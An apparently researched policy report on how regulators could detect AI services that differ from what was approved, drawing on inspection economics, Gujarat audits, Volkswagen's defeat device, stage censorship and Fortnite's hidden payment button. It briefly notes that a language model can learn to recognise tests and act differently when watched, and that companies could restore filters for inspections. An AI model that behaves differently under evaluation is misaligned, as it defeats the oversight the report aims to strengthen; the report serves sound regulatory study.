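An inspection of 300 conversations has a 26% chance (*d*) of catching a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations. If the penalty is ten times the gain from cheating, the regulator has to inspect about 38% of the time to deter it. With 3,000 conversations, *d* rises to 95% and the regulator has to inspect only about 11% of the time.

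At those rates, the regulator would use an average of about 116 conversations per company in each period with small inspections and about 316 with large ones. Small inspections need fewer because each additional conversation in an inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Large inspections make more sense when each visit has a high fixed cost, such as the cost of sending engineers to a company's offices.

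No inspection rate is high enough to deter violations if the penalty is smaller than the gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation can't by itself deter a company that expects a violation to bring in $5 million, even if the state catches every violation. Bad publicity and lost customers may add to the penalty, but the regulator doesn't control those.

The calculation also applies only to deliberate departures. Many gaps between submitted and deployed systems are accidental, and inspections can't deter a company from making a change it doesn't know about. A company that expects an inspection might still test its own updates more carefully.

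### The inspection game

This section has so far assumed a fixed inspection rate, but a regulator also responds to what companies do. If every company complies, inspections seem wasteful and the regulator is tempted to stop, but companies would then have a reason to break the rules. Game theorists call this the inspection game. In its simplest form, neither side can settle on one choice, so each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

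Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $20,000 and catching a company's departure from its approval prevents $400,000 of harm. If an inspection has a 26% chance of detecting a departure, inspecting pays only if the company departs more than about 19% of the time. In equilibrium, the company departs at that rate and the regulator inspects 38% of the time, as calculated earlier.

In this game, doubling the fine saves the regulator money by letting it halve its inspections, but the company still departs 19% of the time. A better test that raised the chance of detection from 26% to 95% at the same cost would cut departures to about 5%.

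A regulator that can commit to an inspection rate in advance does better still. If a law required inspections 40% of the time, with dates drawn by lottery, the company's best choice would be to always comply. The regulator would then find no violations and have to defend its budget to people who thought the inspections were pointless. The model assumes that both sides know all these numbers, which they rarely do, so experiments are a better guide to how companies respond.

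### Who pays the auditor

One of the most useful experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories had to send the environmental regulator a yearly pollution audit but chose and paid their own auditors. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000.

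*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat readings.

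Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to file such a report. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly for the plants in the reformed group. Pollution from those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones polluted less. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk of severe punishment.

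The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The American accord of September 2026 is uncomfortably similar to Gujarat's old system, because AI companies hire the auditors who will judge their controls. A government could copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning the auditors itself, charging the companies a fixed fee and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The second team would have to work faster than in Gujarat or test a preserved snapshot of the model, since a chatbot can change within ten days.

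### More inspections, chosen at random

During the same period, the researchers also tested whether more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff would help. According to J-PAL, a research network on poverty, the trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants in Gujarat. Each of the 481 plants in the treatment group was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters, for an average of about three a year.

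The 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. But inspectors didn't find more plants polluting at five or more times the limit, and the regulator didn't impose more of its costly penalties. The final version (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator already knowing roughly where to look. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. That figure depends on the researchers' model, and they also found that the regulator's information was poor.

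Expert discretion can be combined with the lottery in the inspection game, although the two seem to conflict. The law can fix the total number of inspections, so that a regulator can't quietly stop doing them, and let people who know the industry choose most of the targets. Choosing the rest at random would keep apparently compliant companies from assuming they won't be inspected, and would show the regulator where its suspicions were wrong.

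### Safety inspections in California and road audits in Indonesia

Random inspections can also reduce harm by themselves. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

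Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team examined. The study couldn't measure how much the threat of inspection changed uninspected firms, so it may have missed part of the benefit. The team used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it judged its inspections by the number of incidents companies report.

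*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Some villages learned, after receiving the funds but before starting work, that the chance of a government audit had risen from about 4% to practically 100%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and wages, and compared the likely cost with what each village said it had spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Raising the chance of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

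So almost 20% was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. In the earlier formula, *q* was close to 1, but *d* and *F* were probably low. The auditors' findings were mostly procedural and rarely strong enough to prove a crime. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests some of them replaced one kind of corruption with another.

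Olken also tried getting villagers to monitor the projects by inviting them to public meetings. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but on average had little effect on the missing money. They reduced missing wages, probably because villagers had a personal interest in being paid, but had no effect on missing materials. Complaints from chatbot users may be similarly lopsided, since users have more reason to report a filter that blocks their homework than one that lets too much through.

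### Does advance notice matter?

In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. The inspectors made more than 16,000 assessments against 113 indicators. The share of standards that hospitals met differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily have been chance.

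Surprise inspections may still be useful despite this finding. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so hospitals that were told in advance had little to gain by preparing. Both groups also met about 96% of the standards, leaving few faults for a surprise visit to uncover.

Before the pandemic, the FDA almost always inspected American drug plants without warning, but it generally gave foreign plants notice, sometimes 12 weeks ahead. Investigators told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that this notice made it harder to see how a plant worked day to day, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). They also often had to rely on interpreters supplied by the company they were inspecting.

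The FDA's trial of short-notice and unannounced visits in India in 2014 and 2015 exposed widespread violations, including falsified quality records, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*. But the agency had chosen plants it already suspected, so it is unclear how much surprise contributed to these findings. The FDA discontinued the programme, then announced in May 2025 that it would use unannounced foreign inspections more widely. It said then that it had found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign firms had often had weeks to prepare. Evidently many factory faults are hard to fix or hide in that time.

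The FDA combines wide coverage with targeting when it chooses plants to inspect. An inspection is mandatory for any plant that has never had a routine one or hasn't had one for five years, and the agency ranks the others by risk. For 2020 it planned 1,500 routine inspections from a list of about 4,200 plants, with 450 mandatory visits and 1,050 to the riskiest of the rest. The pandemic shifted this mix towards mandatory inspections. GAO found that they made up more than 80% of the routine inspections planned for 2022, which left little capacity for high-risk plants inspected more recently.

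In 2026 the FDA also began testing one-day inspections. According to Pharma Industrial India's *US FDA launches one day inspections to boost oversight*, the agency had completed about 46 by late April. Most confirmed compliance, and the agency extended some when investigators found significant problems.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Surprise laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars, because their software detected when they were being tested. Under American rules, a laboratory put the car on rollers and a driver followed a published pattern of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. The wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen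 oxides, which irritate the lungs, rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

Full pollution controls would have made Volkswagen's cars use more fuel, wear out some parts sooner or need more frequent refills of a cleaning fluid, depending on the model. Avoiding these drawbacks let the company sell cars that were cheap to run and seemed clean.

The research group that exposed this, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had set out to show that diesels sold under strict American rules were clean on the road, as an example for Europe. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which put portable instruments in three cars in 2013 and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the roller test at the California Air Resources Board's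 laboratory.

After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. That December it began recalling about 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulators tested updated cars and found their emissions on the road were still far too high. They also wrote a new laboratory test that ran one part of the standard cycle repeatedly, and emissions rose as the test went on. Federal and Californian officials refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device". About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

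Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. Buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners cost far more. The company also admitted that it had earlier updated the software in cars already on the road. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode during normal driving and wearing out their parts, so they had the software use the steering angle to recognise tests more accurately. Volkswagen told customers that the update would improve their cars.

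Repeating the standard test would not have caught this, because *p* in the detection formula was close to zero on the laboratory rollers and close to 1 on the road. The regulator would have learned less from 3,000 laboratory tests than from one long drive.

Europe had been working on road tests before the scandal, and they became compulsory for new car models in September 2017. A car must now complete a trip of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways while portable instruments measure its emissions. At first it could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, a margin the EU later cut to 1.43. Authorities also test cars already in use, including some borrowed from ordinary owners. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to make at least one market check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The European Commission can also test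 cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

American regulators kept the standard test but told manufacturers in September 2015 that they would add other tests without publishing their details. A manufacturer can design software around a known speed pattern much more easily than around one it has never seen.

### Testing AI through ordinary accounts

The closest AI equivalent of the road test is for an inspector to buy an account and use the service as a customer would, much as Britain's theatre censor once sent inspectors to sit in the audience. The inspector then gets the same prompts, filters and routing as the public. The company or the model may still detect the test, for example because the account has no history or connects from a government office's internet address.

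Regulators could borrow an idea from Europe's car checks and recruit ordinary users who agree to share some of their conversations or ask a few extra questions. Their accounts would have real histories, and the extra questions would arrive in the middle of real work. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and regulators can't ask members of the public to request instructions for making a weapon. Those requests would need the regulators' own testers, legally protected from prosecution by the company for breaking its terms. The company might still ban their accounts automatically, which would at least show that this safeguard works.

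An inspector needs several accounts, because the service may differ between countries, languages, the app and the API, or free and paid plans. Four regions, three price plans and two ways of connecting make 24 combinations. If an inspector spreads 300 conversations evenly over them, each gets about 12. The inspector would then have about a 28% chance of missing a fault that affects one in ten conversations in a single combination. Sending the same question through several combinations at the same time would help to distinguish differences between them from updates made between tests. The inspector would also need local payment cards and phone numbers, since a connection that only appears to come from Brazil may not get the Brazilian version.

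Like the identity tests, tests run through accounts can show that the answers have changed but seldom show why. An inspector usually needs the company's records to find the cause.

### Logs and change records

Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers usually see only a system's inputs and outputs, while regulators may get documents, logs or the system's internals, and that no single group sees everything. With access to logs, an inspector can examine real users' conversations. A random sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that occurs once in about 33,000 conversations. The sample also includes long exchanges and strange requests that a tester might never think of.

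Software would have to do most of the searching through logs, and it will miss faults it doesn't recognise. The company's own classifier is a poor choice because it would probably miss the same harmful answers it let through before. Logs also contain medical questions, business secrets and other private material, so the inspector might have to search them inside the company's systems and take away only redacted examples. Some logs will be gone by the time of the inspection. Anthropic kept Fable 5 conversations for only 30 days, so a yearly inspection there would miss about eleven months of use.

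A company could also remove embarrassing conversations before the inspector arrived. To make that harder, it could publish a hash of each day's log at midnight, and the inspector could choose the sample afterwards. If the company later deleted a conversation, the log would no longer match the published hash. The hash wouldn't reveal a conversation that the company had never recorded.

Inspectors can find things in change records that they can't find through conversations. They might find that engineers lowered a filter's threshold without anyone testing the new setting, and that no user has yet run into the difference. They can also choose a few changes and ask who approved them and what tests they passed. But they face the same problem as the Indonesian auditors, because incomplete paperwork is much easier to find than a dangerous change that nobody recorded. A company's records can also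 be complete even if its decisions were bad.

The records are more useful when the inspector compares them with outside tests. If an account starts getting different answers on June 12, something in the records for that day should explain the change. A missing entry is a good reason to look further, although the answers may have changed for another reason, such as new pages in the system's search results. A regulator could continuously run cheap tests through accounts and visit the company only when the test results and records didn't match, much as the FDA extends its one-day inspections when something looks wrong.

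The regulator should also decide in advance what counts as a violation. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. They were using different definitions of fairness, so more testing wouldn't have settled the argument. An AI company that fails a spot check will have a strong incentive to propose a different measure.

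### What carries over from factories and cars

The Gujarat findings about auditors probably carry over best to AI, because they concern people's incentives. An auditor who needs the client's business next year has the same reason to be lenient about a chatbot as about a dye factory. Unfamiliar tests are also useful for AI, as they were with Volkswagen, and may be more useful, since a language model can learn to recognise tests without an engineer writing code to detect them.

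Testing a chatbot costs far less than a pollution audit, which needed several visits and laboratory work, because software can hold hundreds of conversations in an hour. Testing each of the 1,245 services filed in China with 300 conversations would take 373,500 conversations. Software could run these easily, though reading them would be a lot of work. A regulator could test every approved service every month, making *q* equal to 1, and spend its money on improving *d*. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so it could inspect them all and choose the days and questions at random.

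Advance notice is probably more harmful with AI than with drugs. An AI company can restore an approved filter minutes before a visit and remove it when the inspector leaves, whereas a drug factory can't replace its ventilation system overnight. The inspector also has no physical product, such as a car, to keep as evidence. Unless the company digitally signs its answers or has to preserve every configuration, the only evidence is the inspector's own recording, and the company can say that the recorded answer was a rare accident.

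Hosted software is also cheap to repair. Volkswagen had to deal with millions of cars it had already sold, and that cost was a large part of its punishment. An AI company can correct a hosted filter for every user in an afternoon. This helps users but removes most of the cost of being caught. A regulator that wants the same deterrent has to make up the difference with fines or restrictions.

Targeting inspections may also help less. Gujarat's regulator could concentrate on the dirtiest plants partly because a dirty plant tends to stay dirty. An AI service with a good record can become the worst on the market after one update, so last year's results are a less reliable guide for inspectors. A list of companies' recent changes to their services might be a better guide, provided that companies have to supply it.

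## What happened when approved plays, comedy, games and apps differed from what the public got?

The public sometimes got plays, stand-up comedy, video games and phone apps that differed from what reviewers had approved, long before AI regulators faced the same problem. Some reviewers saw only a script before giving their approval, while others could run the finished product.

### The Lord Chamberlain's scripts

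From 1737 to 1968 the Lord Chamberlain, a senior official of the royal household, decided which new plays the British public could see. The Theatres Act 1843 required theatre managers to send him a copy of each new play at least seven days before the first performance. He could ban a play to protect "good manners, decorum or the public peace", according to the University of Bristol Theatre Collection. More often he licensed a play on condition that the company cut or changed certain lines.

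His office was fussy about words. Counsel's *Masters of the Revels* describes how, in *Vasco*, a play the Oxford Theatre Group took to Edinburgh in 1960, a character who had "had plenty of women" had to have "been with plenty of women" instead. An actor could have made the approved line ruder than the original through tone, timing or gesture, since a script records little of these. The office sometimes tried to control them too, and in one production it objected to the angle at which a character carried a ladder. But it could learn how a play looked on stage only by sending somebody to watch, which it did from time to time, often after a complaint, but couldn't do for every performance.

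Actors at Theatre Workshop, Joan Littlewood's company in east London, improvised in rehearsal and kept improvising during the run. In autumn 1957 the company staged *You Won't Always Be on Top*, Henry Chapman's play about a building site. The Lord Chamberlain had licensed the script, but observers from his office heard dialogue that wasn't in it, including a passage in which a labourer imitated Winston Churchill opening a public lavatory. The police brought a summons against the manager, the producer, the playwright, the licensee and one actor. A letter in The Spectator's *Theatre Censorship* (1958) quotes the charge as presenting "parts of a new stage play" before the Lord Chamberlain had allowed them. Magistrates convicted them the following April but imposed only small fines.

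The 1843 Act covered every new part added to a play, with no exception for small changes, so every change counted as what the EU's AI Act calls a "substantial modification". If Littlewood had wanted to keep an actor's ad-lib, she would have had to submit it and wait a week, and the cast would have invented several more in the meantime. Nobody could enforce such a rule every night, so in practice officials acted on the changes that they happened to hear or that a member of the audience disliked.

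### Private clubs and *Saved*

Theatres could also avoid the need for a licence. By custom, the Lord Chamberlain's authority extended only to public performances, so a theatre could turn itself into a private club and show its members a play he had refused to license. In 1958 he banned public performances of Tennessee Williams's *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* because it referred to homosexuality, but members of the New Watergate Club saw it at a West End theatre (Dickson-Purdy, *1958*, 2008).

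The Royal Court Theatre took the same route with Edward Bond's *Saved*. The Lord Chamberlain wanted more than thirty cuts and the removal of a scene in which a baby is stoned to death, according to Leeds University Library's *Edward Bond*. Bond and the director, William Gaskill, refused. The play opened on November 3, 1965, as a "private" performance for members of the English Stage Society, according to Royal Court Theatre's *Saved*. Two months later Gaskill and two colleagues received summonses. The prosecution argued that the theatre had let people in without checking that they were members.

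The theatre lost, but apparently for a different reason. *Theatre Censorship* (therealchrisparkle, 2018) explains that the play was unlicensed and technically "for hire", which was enough to break the Act. On that reading, a club with perfect membership records would also have broken the law. Gaskill called the ruling "serious for theatre clubs all over the country". The blog mentions a £50 fine, but according to a 1966 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, Gaskill and the licensee received conditional discharges and the company paid 50 guineas in costs. Fifty guineas was £52.50, so these may be the same payment.

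Nobody had approved *Saved* as Bond wrote it, so it wasn't a case of an approved play changing on stage. Staging it was more like an AI company avoiding review by calling its service private. China's filing rules leave room for that, since lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot for business customers is "public".

Parliament ended the Lord Chamberlain's censorship with the Theatres Act of July 26, 1968 (van Hartesveldt, 2021). From then on, prosecutors could act only after a performance, and they still had to establish what the actors had said and done. Section 9 of the Act let a court take the script as evidence of the performance and assume that the actors had followed it unless someone showed otherwise.

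### How China approves stand-up comedy

China's Regulation on the Administration of Commercial Performances requires the organiser of a show to apply to the local culture department before the performance. The application covers the performers, the dates, the venue, and the programme with audio or video recordings of it. Officials normally have three days to decide, or 20 if foreign performers are involved. The organiser has to apply again to change anything in the application.

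A Beijing licence from March 2023 covers an English-language stand-up show with 81 performances between April 1 and June 20, one a day. Under "content" it lists 15 titles, including "Renting", "Childhood" and "Divorce Lawyer", with a note that these are the approved scripts. The performers were therefore supposed to deliver the same 15 texts at all 81 performances. The Chongqing Nan'an District Culture and Tourism Development Commission (2025) approved a change to another stand-up show, and its notice lists the host's script as a separate item, so the remarks between the jokes needed approval too.

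Under the regulation, changing a programme is an offence even if the new material is harmless. Officials confiscate the proceeds and add a fine of eight to ten times that amount. They calculate the fine for forbidden content, such as anything that harms the nation's honour or public morals, the same way. Organisers and venues that notice forbidden content must stop it and report it to the authorities.

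Officials must check all shows with foreign performers or temporary stages in person, along with a sample of the rest. They must also run a complaints hotline and reward anyone whose complaint proves correct.

### The joke about the dogs

On Saturday, May 13, 2023, the comedian Li Haoshi, known on stage as House, told a Beijing audience about two stray dogs he had adopted. He said that watching them chase a squirrel had reminded him of a slogan praising the Chinese army's conduct and ability to win battles. He told the joke at two shows. An audience member complained on the social network Weibo, according to the BBC's *China's growing comedy scene feels censorship chill*. Worldcrunch reports that the first post appeared at 9:54 that evening, about an hour after the performance.

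Five days later, *Firm that hosted reckless comic fined* (Cui, 2023) reported that the city's culture bureau had found that the joke wasn't in the script and that Li had added it deliberately. The organiser was a subsidiary of Xiaoguo, one of the country's biggest comedy companies. Cai, in the South China Morning Post, quoted the bureau as saying that the company and Li had "wantonly tampered with the preapproved content". The bureau confiscated 1.33 million yuan and imposed a fine of 13.35 million yuan ($1.9 million), about ten times as much, which was the highest multiple allowed. It also suspended the company's Beijing shows indefinitely. Xiaoguo dismissed Li, stopped performing throughout China and blamed "major loopholes" in its management. The police detained Li, and by August 2026 he had not returned to the stage in mainland China.

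Worldcrunch emphasises that officials had approved Li's material. Xiaoguo had sent them a printed script and a video of him reading it. This seems to conflict with the bureau's finding, but both accounts can be true if Li recorded the approved text and then added a line when he performed live. Outsiders can't tell whether he did without seeing the script. The video was also weak evidence, because it only showed that Li could perform the approved version when he knew the censor would be watching.

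The same article, which uses pseudonyms for some comedians, reports that minutes before the late show a staff member rushed backstage to warn the performers that officials were on their way and everyone would have to be extremely careful. The inspectors therefore probably saw a tamer show than the audience had seen two hours earlier.

### Comedy after the fine

Chinese officials already knew that approving scripts gave them limited control. In 2019 the culture ministry proposed on-site monitoring as well as script review for stand-up and crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. Zhang's *China airs tighter content rules to rein in live streaming* quotes the draft on the "weak links" in existing checks. After the Li case, more of the content review fell to companies. In an October 2025 text, China's Ministry of Culture and Tourism (2025) tells operators of new kinds of venue to strengthen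 their own content review. The text may be a draft, because its date is incomplete.

Stand-up shows largely disappeared from Chinese streaming sites for about a year, then returned in August 2024. In the first half of 2025, the number of live shows rose 54% on a year earlier and box-office revenue rose 135%, according to Caixin Global's *China's stand-up comedy boom faces a reality check* (2025). The business evidently survived the fine, but comedians say they have become more cautious. One told Worldcrunch that even the word "central" had to become "above", presumably because it suggests the central government.

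Inspectors can prove that a show ran late more easily than they can prove that it departed from its approved script. In a routine spot check on April 19, 2024, the cultural enforcement team in the city of Xiamen compared a venue's surveillance video with its permit. The permit ended at 11 p.m., but the video showed a performance still going at 11:36 p.m. on April 13. To find an added joke, someone would have had to listen to the whole show and compare it with the script.

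### The song about Weishan Lake

The best-known recent case also began with an audience complaint. On July 24, 2026, Guo Degang, China's most prominent crosstalk performer, sang a song from a 1950s film about guerrillas fighting the Japanese. He changed "it is quiet along Weishan Lake" to "it is quiet in the Forbidden City", according to the Associated Press's *China investigates comedian after he altered a revolutionary song lyric onstage* (2026). Officials in Wuhan had approved the show but not the new lyric.

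On September 7 Wuhan's culture bureau confiscated 48,687.40 yuan from the organiser and fined it 486,874 yuan, ten times as much. The theatre had to pay 110,000 yuan, as Xinhua reported. That is the sum of the maximum fines for failing to stop forbidden content and failing to report it. The bureau had expected theatre staff to recognise an unapproved lyric during a live show and intervene. It promised to deal severely with the people involved but didn't say what would happen to Guo. A later Associated Press report (2026) said Guo had not performed in public since.

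CNA's *Organiser fined US$72,500 over Chinese comedy star’s on-stage rewrite of revolutionary song* reports that the bureau cited both the unapproved change and the forbidden content, so it isn't clear how much the change mattered on its own. Chinese internet users quoted by United Daily News thought the new words were the real problem. Guo had replaced a lake with the Forbidden City, which people often use as shorthand for China's leadership, in a song where the sun is about to set. The bureau probably wouldn't have imposed the same fine if he had substituted another lake.

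Tian Chang points out in HK01 that improvisation is part of crosstalk, whose performers have a special term for jokes they make up in response to the room. People buy tickets partly to hear these jokes. In late 2025, after complaints about one of Guo's crosstalk shows in Beijing, officials told the organisers to rework the script. People joked that crosstalk performers would soon have to recite their lines like schoolchildren.

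### Hidden scenes in *San Andreas*

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a private body that the games industry set up in 1994, assigns age ratings to American video games. Publishers aren't legally required to get a rating, but large shops generally won't stock an unrated game. In 2004 a publisher normally filled in a questionnaire and sent a video of the game's most extreme content. The raters watched the video but didn't play the finished game before its release.

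*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* came out for the PlayStation 2 in October 2004 with a Mature rating from the ESRB, for players aged 17 and over. Its developer, Rockstar Games, had disabled an interactive sex scene but left the files on the disc, and the ESRB didn't know about them. In June 2005, days after the PC version went on sale, a Dutch programmer named Patrick Wildenborg released a small modification called Hot Coffee that switched the scene back on.

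Rockstar at first blamed hackers for altering its game. That explanation became hard to defend when PlayStation owners, who couldn't have added anything to the disc, reached the same scene with a cheat device. On July 20, 2005, the ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only. This raised the age limit by only one year, to 18, but most big American retailers refused to sell Adults Only games and took *San Andreas* off their shelves. Rockstar stopped production and later released a version without the scene under the old rating.

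The ESRB then told publishers to either disclose any relevant content on the disc, including content players weren't meant to reach, or remove it before release. It also introduced fines of up to $1 million for serious failures to disclose. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled its own case against Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two. The companies had to ensure their future submissions to the ratings board covered everything in a game, but paid no fine for *San Andreas*.

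The board applied its new approach again in May 2006, when it raised the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from Teen to Mature. The reasons were a locked file that let modified versions show topless characters, and more detailed gore than the raters had considered. Players could see the gore without modifying the game, but the board had based its rating on a selection that wasn't representative enough.

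### Fortnite's second payment button

Apple reviews every iPhone app and update before it reaches the App Store, and its reviewers have the program itself. According to evidence in the lawsuit described below, about 500 reviewers handled roughly 100,000 submissions a week. That is about 200 each, or 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week.

In August 2020 Epic Games submitted an update to its game Fortnite. Apple's rules required players to pay for virtual goods through Apple, which took 30%. The submitted app followed that rule when Apple tested it, but it contained code that checked Epic's servers for which payment options to display. On August 13, after Apple had approved the update, Epic changed the servers' response so that players who opened the shop saw a second button that let them pay Epic directly, at a discount of about 20%.

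Nobody had to download anything new, because Epic had made the change on its own servers. Developers often use such "hotfixes" to repair bugs or adjust a game between updates, and Apple allowed many of them. Apple objected to this one because Epic had hidden a feature it knew was forbidden.

Epic wanted Apple to notice the change, and its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, emailed Apple that morning to say that the company would stop following the payment rules. Apple removed Fortnite from its store within hours, and Epic immediately filed a lawsuit it had already prepared. People who had already installed the game could keep playing and paying Epic, which collected about $12.2 million through the new button by the end of October.

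In September 2021 a federal judge rejected most of Epic's claims against Apple and ruled that Epic had broken its contract. She ordered Epic to pay Apple 30% of the money it had collected, the same commission it would have owed anyway. Removal from the American App Store cost Epic far more, because Fortnite didn't return until May 2025.

### What each reviewer had to work with

The Lord Chamberlain had the least evidence of what the public would see, because he judged plays from their scripts. A script, much like a safety report on an AI model, can be complete and accurate and still leave out what determines how the public experiences the result. Much of China's filing procedure for AI depends on such documents, as do Europe's assessments of high-risk systems. The ESRB's video was closer to the product, but the publisher chose what went into it, as an AI company does when it selects which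 tests to report.

Apple ran the actual Fortnite app before approving it, but the product changed about ten days later. This may be the most useful of the cases for AI regulators. If Apple had published a hash of the approved app, every player could have checked it on August 13 and found a match, because only a remote server's response had changed. A company can likewise loosen a chatbot's filter without changing the model's weights. Comparing the approved product with the installed one can't detect such a change, so reviewers have to ask which parts of the system the company can alter remotely, and then test those parts again.

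*San Andreas* is a different case because the objectionable material was in the product all along, locked in a way that someone outside the company could undo. The ESRB began requiring publishers to disclose locked content, so that its ratings covered this material as well as what players would normally see. Government testers follow similar reasoning when they ask for a model without its safeguards. The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't fix the safeguards on those copies after release.

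The theatre and comedy cases are closest to a model's ordinary variation, because a play changes slightly every night, just as a chatbot words its answers differently each time. But an inspector can check a line in a play against the approved script. A chatbot has no such script, so a regulator can only approve a rate of acceptable answers, and one bad answer doesn't prove that the company has changed anything.

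China's rule against altering an approved programme could still work for the parts of an AI system that people write down. A regulator could treat the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds as the programme, and make it an offence to change them without approval. An inspector would then only have to prove that the company had changed a threshold, and wouldn't have to wait for someone to be harmed. The generative AI rules contain no such direct ban. Copying the whole performance rule would be a mistake, because even a three-day wait is too long when a filter has just failed. Companies could instead make urgent fixes immediately and report them the same day, and apply in advance only to loosen a restriction.

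If one bad line can bring a fine of ten times a show's proceeds, a careful organiser will also cut many harmless lines to be safe. An AI company facing the same threat would probably make its chatbot refuse more questions.

### Where the comparison fails

City officials in Beijing could have checked everything the audience heard over 81 nights of stand-up by sending one person to every show, but no regulator can review more than a tiny fraction of what a service as large as ChatGPT produces.

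The complaints that exposed Li and Guo also depended on an audience. When hundreds of people hear a joke, one complaint is enough to alert an official. A chatbot's answer is usually seen only by the person who asked for it. Somebody who wanted instructions for a poison won't report the chatbot for supplying them, and somebody who gets bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad. Grok's pictures on X were an exception because Grok posted them in public. Complaints will probably expose offensive content more reliably than content that helps people do harm.

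Responsibility is also clearer in the older cases. Li chose to tell his joke, Rockstar's staff built the hidden scene, and Epic's engineers wrote the payment button. When the ESRB asks a publisher what is on a disc, somebody at the company knows the answer. An AI developer can list its filters and prompts, but it can't list what its model might output, because nobody wrote the outputs in advance. If developers had to disclose hidden content, their replies would therefore be honest but incomplete, and regulators would have to rely more on testing.

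AI reviewers have a large advantage in testing. The Lord Chamberlain had to license a play before he could see how it would be performed later in its run. A reviewer with access to a chatbot can hold 10,000 conversations with it before release, in several languages and with the filters on and off. If something goes wrong later, the reviewer can put the same question to the same snapshot many times and estimate how often it fails, whereas nobody could restage Li's Saturday show to find out whether the joke was a habit.

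That advantage helps only if reviewers use it. The outside examiner in China's 2025 standard works mostly from records and interviews, much as the Lord Chamberlain worked from scripts, though the Lord Chamberlain could not see the performance beforehand.

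## Why are the same content rules enforced unevenly?

Officials can treat two products very differently under the same content rule. Enforcement may depend on where the product is available, which company runs it and when somebody checks, and officials may pursue only part of what the rule forbids. There are examples of all four kinds of unevenness in older content regimes, and already some in AI regulation.

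### A film certificate that stopped at the town boundary

In August 1979 Britain's national film board, the BBFC, passed *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, a comedy about a man mistaken for the Messiah. It gave the film an AA certificate, which admitted anyone aged 14 or over, after lawyers advised that it wasn't blasphemous. But local councils could overrule the board in their own areas.

*Monty Python's Life of Brian, British Local Censorship, and the "Pythonesque"* (Egan, 2015) traces councils' decisions through the board's files and local newspapers. Of the 101 councils that had considered the film by mid-1980, 62 had kept its AA certificate, 28 had raised it to an adults-only X, and 11 had banned the film. The distributor refused to supply the film wherever a council changed the certificate, so an X had the same effect as a ban, and 39 councils in total kept the film out.

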